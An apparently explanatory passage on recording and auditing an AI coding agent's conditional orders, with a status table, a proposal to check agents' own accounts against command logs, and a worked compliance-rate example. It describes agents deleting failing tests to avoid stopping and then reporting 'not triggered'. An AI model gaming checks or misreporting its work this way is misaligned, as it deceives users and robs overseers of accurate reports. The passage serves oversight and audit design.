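| A test failed, and the agent stopped and reported it | Satisfied |
| A test failed, and the agent carried on | Violated |
| The agent had deleted a test that would have failed | Condition prevented by the agent |

In 2025 OpenAI proposed recording the scope of an agent's task in a form, with fields for the tools the agent may use, the latest time it may work and the most it may spend, so that the platform can enforce and audit these limits. A similar record of conditional orders could accompany that form, with a line for each occasion.

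The last status depends on what would have happened otherwise. This is usually hard to establish, as it was for the robot that may have kept another robot out of a corner. It is easier for programmers because they keep old versions of their files and can run the original tests on the agent's finished program. If a test fails and is missing from the agent's version, the agent prevented the condition. If all the original tests pass, the agent has repaired the program, and the order was not triggered. A shop can't check in the same way whether customers would have complained if the form had been easier to find.

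"Condition prevented by the agent" should not imply wrongdoing, because the test may have been out of date and the user may have agreed to remove it. The line should also state what the agent did and whether anyone approved it, so that a person can judge. Any action the agent took without a trigger needs a separate entry, since none of the four statuses covers a needless report.

An agent can't be the only one to keep this record. If it doesn't notice a trigger, it will write "not triggered" in good faith, and if it deleted the test to avoid reporting a failure, it has a reason to write the same thing. Wherever possible, ordinary code should record whether the condition held. For example, Anthropic suggests using hooks to log every command the agent runs. A reviewer could compare that log, which would include the command that deleted the test, with the agent's own account.

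Suppose the record covers 200 occasions: 150 not triggered, 30 satisfied, 5 violated and 15 prevented. If the user counts everything except violations as compliance, the compliance rate is 195/200, or 97.5%. If she counts only the occasions on which a test failed, the rate is 30/35, or 86%. If she then finds that the agent deleted the test on all 15 prevented occasions to avoid stopping, she may reasonably count those occasions against it, which lowers the rate to 30/50, or 60%.
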